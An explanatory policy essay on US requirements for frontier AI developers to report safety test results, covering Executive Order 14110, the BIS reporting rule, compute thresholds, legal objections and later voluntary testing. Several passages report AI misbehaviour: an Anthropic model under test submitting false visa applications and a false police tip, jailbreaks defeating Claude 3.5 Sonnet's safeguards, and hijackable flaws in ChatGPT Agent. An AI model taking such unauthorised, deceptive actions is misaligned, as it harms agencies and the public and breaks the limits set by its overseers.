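# Should frontier AI developers be required to report safety test results to the US government?

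## The 2023 order to report safety test results

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, test those models for dangerous abilities before release. In October 2023, President Biden ordered them to report the results to the US government. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and lasted about a year, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of early December 2026, no federal statute has replaced it. Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it and has passed none of them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Six leading companies have promised the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*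 (Stan, 2026). In October 2026, the White House also told AI companies that they must disclose security incidents. That demand covers what models have done, not their test results, and officials named no penalty for ignoring it, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

### Reporting, publishing, testing and approval

Most of the tests at issue are red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things or reveal dangerous abilities. A biology red team might ask a model for help with each step of growing a pathogen and have specialists grade the answers. A cybersecurity team might give the model a copy of a real program and see whether it can find a way in. Biden's order defined red-teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which covers discriminatory outputs as well as weapons.

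A law could require a developer to do four different things with such tests, and the debate often confuses them. One is to publish the results. Rivals and would-be attackers can then read them, which gives the developer good reason to leave things out. Another is to report them to the government, which can keep them confidential and so can ask for more. An episode from October 2026 shows the difference, though it involved incidents and not test scores. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The company published its own account a day later. Curi and colleagues found that in this account the company confirmed a false tip to the Philadelphia police but gave no details on the other agencies involved.

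Officials who only receive reports rely on the developer to choose the tests and describe them honestly. Government testing removes that dependence but requires access to unreleased models. Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external use.

The strictest requirement is licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a requirement. Biden's order required companies to report but not to obtain approval, and its reporting provisions did not let officials test a model or delay its release.

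### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require frontier AI developers to report safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. Whether the DPA authorizes this requirement was later disputed.

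The duty fell on companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. To count as one, a model had to meet several conditions together. Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels). It had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. And it performed well, or somebody could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order offered three examples of such tasks:

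- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. For example, if the underlying model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it counted even when the public version refused to answer. This makes sense because such safeguards can be easy to remove, especially in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

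Companies had to report their current and planned training of these models and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting that training. They also had to report who owned and who held the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and how the company protected them, since anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. The reports also had to include the model's red-team test results and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as making changes that improved those results.

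The tests were supposed to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had not yet written. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on four subjects: whether a model could help non-state actors get or use biological weapons, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could affect events online or in the physical world by operating software and tools, and whether it could copy and spread itself. Under this wording, companies did not have to run any tests, so a developer that had never looked into biological risk had no results on it to report.

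The definition of a dual-use model depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until the model exists. So the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duty, in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It also set interim conditions based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that ran the scheme, proposed modest changes the following year.

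| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second; machines in one data centre; network links above 100 Gbit/s | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second; links above 300 Gbit/s; no single-site condition |

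The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model of DNA or protein sequences can be dangerous at a fraction of a chatbot's size. The threshold for computing clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At 40 percent of the maximum, it would need about a month. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they built models themselves.

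### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January announced that these companies now had to share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2 could not ensure this by itself, because it set no pass mark and no waiting period. Boak also reported that the companies had committed to a set of test categories but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so officials would have struggled to compare results between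 firms.

A single survey quickly becomes outdated in this industry. In September 2024 BIS proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) and took comments for a month. Any US person or company that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planned to do either within six months would have to notify BIS by email. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

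The notice would contain no test results. The company would provide those later, in answers to questions from BIS, which it would have 30 calendar days to submit. The questions would cover the matters listed in section 4.2 and, although the order does not include this, other information on safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The company would have 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete and seven days to clarify an answer if BIS asked, with the option of requesting more time. A company whose large training runs had stopped would still have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

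Suppose a developer plans in March to begin a large training run in August. It notifies BIS of the plan by 15 April, months before there is a model to test, and answers the first questions by describing its plans and security measures. It reports test results in a later round. But the proposed rule sets filing dates by the calendar rather than by a model's release, so a developer could finish testing a model and put it on sale between two filings without breaking the rule.

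The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-team results and safety practices (Chaudhry, 2024, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). It also proposed a confidential channel for workers at the companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly asked for a voluntary channel open to company staff and third parties (IAPS, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). Either channel would give BIS information to check a company's answers against, which the proposed rule otherwise lacked.

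BIS expected the burden to be light. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or eight weeks of one person's time, and 1,000 hours each for five companies, or about half a full-time job. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that all the companies were well-resourced technology firms and that the threshold of 10^26 operations was above all or virtually all the models then in use.

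Very little is public about what the companies filed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 30 October, the order's first anniversary, stated that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The Department of Commerce said the same in almost the same words. Neither named a company, gave a number of reports or described a finding. Much of this silence is due to the DPA, which bars officials from disclosing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. The only accounts of the filings therefore come from the administration that ordered them. More than seven months after the survey went out, BIS published a range of zero to 15 companies, which does not show how many of the reports concerned finished models and how many concerned plans.

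### Compute as the trigger

Whether a model fell under the duty came down to arithmetic. For a large language model the usual approximation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more happen when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. The BIS proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If BIS had counted the pair as one, every model's figure would have halved.

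Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10^26, just over. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and it would be hard to argue that its danger changes there. By the same formula, training a biological model with ten billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^23 operations, just above the lower threshold of 10^23.

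The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can forecast it before training starts, because it has to book the chips and assemble the data first. No other available trigger would support a notice of training runs planned for the next six months. With a compute threshold, officials also don't have to argue about whether a model is dangerous before they have any information about it. A company can use the formula above to check whether it must report, and BIS can check the answer against the size of the company's cluster.

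The figure, though, measures the computation that went into a model. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds. One difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion of them at a time, trained on the same 17 trillion tokens, needs about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

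The faster the compute needed for a given ability falls, the sooner a fixed threshold stops covering new models with that ability. Suppose an ability takes 10^27 operations to produce today, ten times the threshold. If the compute needed halves every year, a developer could reproduce the ability below the threshold in a little over three years. If it falls to a third each year, that would take about two years, and if it falls to a tenth, one year. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how sensitive the result is. At any of them, the first company to reach the ability would have to report, but a later company that reached it below the threshold would not, even though its model was just as capable.

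Computation after the main training run causes a second problem. BIS partly anticipated this and defined training to include fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. But the proposed trigger was a training run above 10^26 operations, and the text does not make clear whether a developer should add several smaller runs together. The threshold also excludes computation at the time of use. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it a thousand times and keeps the best attempt, may do things that its training compute would not predict.

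BIS could have changed the threshold, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly, but it is not obvious whether it should have been raised or lowered. One reason to raise it is that, as budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. However, efficiency gains also allow capable models to stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

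A capability trigger would tie reporting to what makes a model dangerous. The order's own definition of a dual-use model works this way, covering models that lower the barrier to making weapons or help someone attack computer systems. But applying such a trigger requires tests, which come only after the developer has paid to train the model. It would also reward developers for not testing, since a company that never measured its model's skill in virology could truthfully say it knew of no dangerous capability. Compute works better for deciding who must report, and capability tests work better for deciding what the report should contain. Section 4.2 roughly followed this division.

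Revenue is even simpler to check because it appears in a company's accounts, and a threshold of some hundreds of millions of dollars would exempt start-ups and universities. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and no product. It would also cover a large firm with an unremarkable model, unless the law set a compute threshold too, as California's 2025 frontier AI law does. A revenue threshold would probably have changed little in the 2024 proposal, because BIS already expected to reach only large companies.

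### The administration's case

Biden's officials' statements about the reporting requirement rest on four claims, though the officials never presented them as a formal argument. The first is that developers know things about the risks of their models that officials do not. The second is that developers may not share this information unless they have to. The third is that officials could use it. The fourth is that collecting it would cost little and burden few companies.

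The claim about knowledge has good support, some of it from BIS itself. BIS could say only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its threshold, so it did not have a clear view of the industry. Later events also support the claim. On 8 October 2026, the State Department learned that an Anthropic model had sent it false visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic itself had discovered the incidents only in late September, according to the government statement that Curi and colleagues printed, so no reporting duty could have produced the information before then.

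Evidence that companies would withhold results is weaker. In its published reasoning for the rule, BIS cited no case of a developer refusing to share a test result. Companies do have motives to withhold them, since a bad result can delay a product, invite lawsuits or reveal weak points to a competitor. A mandatory survey also makes little sense unless a voluntary request would fall short. The Anthropic episode is consistent with either view, because the company came forward without a statute compelling it, but after a delay that drew a White House warning about late notification.

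The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the Federal Register how officials would have used the reports, and the uses it listed concern defense more than public safety. The government would learn which models were reliable and secure enough to build into military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. It could decide whether to encourage the development of particular kinds of model. If a test showed that a model helped with weapons, the government could invest in countermeasures or ensure that adequate safeguards protected the model from theft and misuse. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said more generally in the bureau's announcement that the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

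These are sensible uses, but they depend on powers that section 4.2 did not grant. An official who read an alarming result could warn other agencies or press the company to act, but would have needed another law to stop a release. This claim has the least support of the four. There is no published example of a report leading to a decision, though one could exist without the public knowing because the filings are confidential.

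BIS forecast that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, which is trivial for companies that can afford 10^26 operations. But BIS wanted the rule, so its forecast was not independent, and it expected the number of companies covered to grow as the technology spread unless it revised the thresholds. The estimate also excludes the damage from a leak. The reports would have given one agency details of the security arrangements and known weaknesses of the country's most advanced models. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how it should collect and store it.

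## Objections to the reporting duty and its revocation in 2025

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Critics first attacked the legal basis of the reporting duty, then its details. In November 2023, weeks after Biden's order, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *The AI Executive Order* that it expected attention to turn to whether a president can use an executive order to compel private companies to disclose information. Biden had relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The section, as printed in the U.S. Code (2017), lets the president obtain from any person such information "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence on industry studies, under which the president can use this power to assess how well American industry could meet defense needs.

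Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, made the fullest case that section 4.2 went too far. Mehra accepted that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the president wide discretion, but argued that this discretion serves the administration of the Act, which Mehra read as a law about getting the country the goods it needs for defense. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and order ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and section 4.2 required companies to report information about their models rather than produce more of them. On this reading, BIS could survey chip makers to learn whether the military could get enough chips, but it could not use the same power to monitor the safety of a commercial chatbot. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar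 point at a House hearing in March 2024, warning that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production (Washington Times, 2024).

The best reply is in Bullock (2024), *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. The DPA does not require surveys to end, and it is not limited to arms production. Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act outside the arms industry, for example to supply California with natural gas in 2000 and 2001. BIS had already surveyed the AI industry in 1994, before Congress added the sentence on industry studies to section 705 in 2003, so that sentence probably confirmed an existing practice.

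Bullock conceded that past surveys were mostly one-off studies of a particular industry. The legal objection is therefore stronger against the rule BIS proposed in September 2024 than against the survey it sent that January. The survey was a single set of questions for one industry, much like those BIS had sent for decades. The rule would have run indefinitely and let BIS ask about matters beyond those listed in the order, so a court could have struck down the rule while upholding the survey.

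Mehra also invoked *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra found none because the order targeted harms such as fraud, bias and unlabelled AI content. But the order's text in the U.S. Code shows that those aims come from the opening sections, which introduce the whole document. Section 4.2 covered models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks or evade human control, which is much closer to defense. Mehra even thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So the two sides disagreed more about the purposes for which the government may seek the information than about whether the DPA can reach AI companies.

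Another objection relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in vague statutory wording. According to an article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, the DPA uses this kind of wording. But the doctrine fits a reporting duty poorly. Mehra had no figure for the cost, and even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was too low by a factor of 100, the duty would cost $100 million a year at $200 an hour. By contrast, *West Virginia v. EPA*, the leading case on the doctrine, concerned how the entire country generates its electricity.

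The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the DPA is an emergency law and AI is not an emergency. This is a weak reading of the statute, since the Act's provision on critical components and technology covers defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". But the objection also reflects an older worry about presidential power. Bullock quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reporting rule but also urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

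No court ruled on these objections. Bullock noted that a challenger would probably have to be a company that had to report, and none of the leading companies objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

The DPA has remained in force since the order was revoked, except that most of it expired on 30 September 2025 and was not renewed until November, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and, in December, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) and became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A House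 committee voted 41–0 for a renewal to 2031, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by August (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A lapse would matter less to a reporting duty than to other uses of the Act, because section 705 gives the president its information powers for two years after the Act ceases to have effect.

Biden's use of the DPA also became a precedent. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, probably under Title I, which lets the government make companies put its orders first. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the DPA does not cover AI at all. It added that a power to collect information does not make every other demand lawful.

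### What the trade associations asked for

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, while the main trade associations wanted a lighter version. Three of these associations filed comments on 11 October 2024, the deadline: CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

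| | Frequency | Scope | Confidentiality and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Every six or twelve months; 60 days to answer questions | A short confirmation for anything already reported and unchanged; a list of exempt activities | Explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests; published security protocols; a safer channel than email |
| SIIA | Every six or twelve months | Only data critical to national security; room for explanatory answers | Clarity on freedom-of-information requests; isolated storage with access controls; a safer channel than email |
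| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Every twelve months | Guidance on whether to report the same cluster again | Confidential treatment; secure storage; exemption from freedom-of-information requests |

Two leading developers took a similar position. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

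All three associations said that BIS's estimate of about 333 hours of work a year per company was too low. The Chamber's reason was that a report would require input from lawyers and from the teams that run the computing clusters, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand. None of the three associations offered its own estimate. If the true number were ten times higher, a company would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work.

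BIS wanted notice of large training runs planned for the next six months. Reports filed every six months would have provided this without gaps. With annual reports, a company could have planned, started and finished a run after the six months covered by one report and before the next was due, and BIS would have learned of it only afterwards. The six-month schedule was therefore a reasonable compromise, while the Chamber's annual schedule would have removed much of the advance warning.

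The associations were most persuasive on security. BIS proposed to take notices by email, and SIIA pointed out that sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another would not protect the file from an attacker who got into the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one software suppliers use to send security attestations to the government's cybersecurity agency. An explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests would have added more clarity than protection, because the DPA already barred officials from publishing the answers in most circumstances.

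SIIA's filing also gives a rare hint of what BIS asked companies in its January 2024 survey. SIIA wanted BIS to refine its questions on performance benchmarks, focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and recognize that outside evaluators can seldom judge whether a model is fit for release. The survey probably covered all three subjects.

### Open-weight developers and investors

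Venture investors and open-weight developers feared that the duty would favor large companies. In November 2023, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology figures, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, warned Biden in a letter that the order could restrict open-source AI. The usual argument is that established companies can absorb the cost of compliance but start-ups cannot. Mehra cites a related warning from the investor Bill Gurley that agencies may write rules that suit the dominant firms if they depend on industry for their knowledge.

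The threshold of 10^26 operations addresses most of the worry about small firms. If an AI chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that, a training run of this size would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. BIS estimated 333 hours of paperwork, which at $200 an hour would cost about $67,000, or about 0.05 percent of the cost of the training run. BIS expected the thresholds to cover at most 15 companies. These were likely to be the size of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) gives as examples.

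Llama 3.1, Meta's leading open-weight model of 2024, fell well below the reporting threshold. Meta trained its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta might still have had to report its computing clusters or its plans for a larger model.

Gurley's concern about regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. The developers that would have had to report asked for lighter requirements, which suggests they did not see the rule as a barrier against rivals. But CCIA also asked BIS to develop its questions in close consultation with the companies likely to exceed the thresholds, and such consultation can lead an agency to adopt the largest companies' view of their industry.

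The Center for Data Innovation also objected that parts of the proposed rule made little sense for open-weight models. The rule asked who owned and possessed a model's weights and how the company protected them, but many people may have worked on an open model informally and across borders, and anyone can hold a copy after release. The center feared that legal duties would discourage people from contributing, and it asked BIS to adjust the reports for open models.

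BIS could have met much of this objection by accepting "released publicly" as an answer to the questions on possession and protection. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded open model would not have had to report unless the fine-tuning itself exceeded 10^26 operations. Red-team results would still cover only the model the developer tested, not versions that others later made by removing its safeguards or training it for new tasks. This limits what officials could learn about open models, but the developer's own tests would be just as useful before release.

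### Republican opposition and the revocation

Republicans combined the legal objection with a broader argument against regulating AI early. By late January 2024, days before the order's first major deadlines, the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against the reporting duty, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that Washington should regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. The party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, calling it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation.

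A defender of the duty could reply that it left companies free to release whatever they liked, but opponents had reason to expect stricter rules to follow. Bullock, who favored the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", and most of the stricter schemes under discussion would have needed the information it collected. Someone who opposed those schemes could reasonably oppose the reporting duty too. The complaint that Biden had bypassed Congress was a separate objection, which a statute would have resolved.

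Trump revoked Biden's entire order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety test results overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Mehra had suggested that month that Trump rewrite the order around specific defense needs instead.

The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect the reports and, with it, the companies' duty to provide them. It also ended the interim compute thresholds. BIS never finalized its rule. It had presented the rule in the Federal Register as a way to carry out Biden's order, so the revocation removed the stated reason for it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order that told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with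 the new policy.

The revocation left in place Section 705 of the DPA and the BIS regulations on industrial surveys that the rule would have amended. While those powers last, a president can order another survey of AI developers without a new act of Congress, though that survey would face the same legal objections. The DPA's limits on disclosure still protect the answers companies had already filed. The Commerce Department's testing agreements with developers also continued, because they were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty.

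## Voluntary federal testing and the companies' changing positions

### The testing agreements

In August 2024, while the 2023 reporting duty was still in force, the AI Safety Institute signed the first testing agreements, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. The institute was a small office that the Commerce Department had set up the year before. Each agreement gave it access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or require anyone to publish the results.

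The institute published some results anyway. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They had tested o1 before its release on hacking, biology and software development, and had given earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models the same tasks. The American hacking test consisted of 40 public challenges like those in security competitions. o1 solved 45 percent of them and the best earlier model 35 percent, a difference of four challenges. A month earlier, the two institutes had reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly available jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, defeated its safeguards in most cases.

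Biden's reporting duty was meant to bring in similar findings, but under voluntary testing officials chose the tests and outsiders could read the results. However, the o1 evaluation came out about two weeks after the model did, and the testers stressed that their time had been limited.

The institute has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (House Science Committee, 2026). He complained that regulation had too often been presented as national security. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in mid-2026 that the centre's tests concentrated on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and that it had agreements with "major AI developers".

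### Executive Order 14409

Trump's own testing scheme began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use these benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

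If a developer plans to give a model to those partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government testers could have it from 2 August, 30 days before the partners. An earlier draft of the order, which Trump had declined to sign less than two weeks before, allowed 90 days, so testing could have started on 3 June. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the change as a concession to industry. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of hacking challenges, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result and check that the developer has fixed the problem.

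Because the benchmark is classified, a company can't determine on its own whether its model is covered, as it could with the 2023 compute threshold. It has to ask the government, which the order allows it to do during development. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI might still test it under a separate agreement.

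The order also doesn't ask developers for their own test results. The Congressional Research Service expected that developers who took part might still face probing questions about red-teaming. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that six months earlier the administration had talked of exploring a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, but that the order doesn't mention it.

On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final but gave no details of the measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the tests are. The Congressional Research Service had already warned of gaps in coverage if large developers declined to take part or if officials defined the covered models too narrowly.

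### How voluntary the arrangements remained

The order cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, but no particular statute. It hardly needs one, because it doesn't require developers to do anything. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the testing provisions authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* described the developers as "voluntold".

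They had some reason to feel that way. By early July 2026, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service mentioned this in passing and named no legal authority for it. The model was apparently Claude Fable 5. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called its removal "terrible" and "ad hoc" and said it damaged relations with allies. Executive Order 14409 cannot have been the basis, since its testing scheme is voluntary. Export controls are possible, since they can restrict foreign access to a technology, but the inference is weak, and the government's published order on testing does not invoke them.

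A developer deciding whether to offer a model for review therefore knows that the government has already shut one down. That makes refusing riskier, but it could also make the developer less willing to show officials an alarming ability, which is what they most need to know about.

On 29 September, the White House announced a different kind of commitment, an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president spoke of working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

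The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

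None of these commitments requires a company or its auditor to send anything to the government. The auditor works for the company, and the compliance review goes to the board. No statute backs the accord, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it "nonbinding".

### The centre's independence

Voluntary testing also depends on the state of the agency doing it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that CAISSI was struggling. The centre had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began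 asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from the news site The Information that three senior officials would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither gives an example of an altered finding. But when the centre published its evaluations, outsiders could at least have noticed if they became more lenient.

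### The record of voluntary disclosure

One good argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The administration finalized its hacking tests about two months after Trump ordered them, while BIS never finished its rule in the almost 15 months between Biden's order and the order's revocation. The NSA can also revise a benchmark when models become too capable for it, without proposing a new regulation and waiting for comments.

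Defenders also argue that companies are more candid with testers who cannot punish them, and a 2025 case supports them. CAISI staff working with OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could combine the flaws to take control of the computer in that session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. A quarterly report to BIS would have been far too slow for such a quick fix, and would have included the flaws only if OpenAI had already found them.

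*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security, since it may sensibly keep its defenses secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise. A confidential report to the government could have settled that question.

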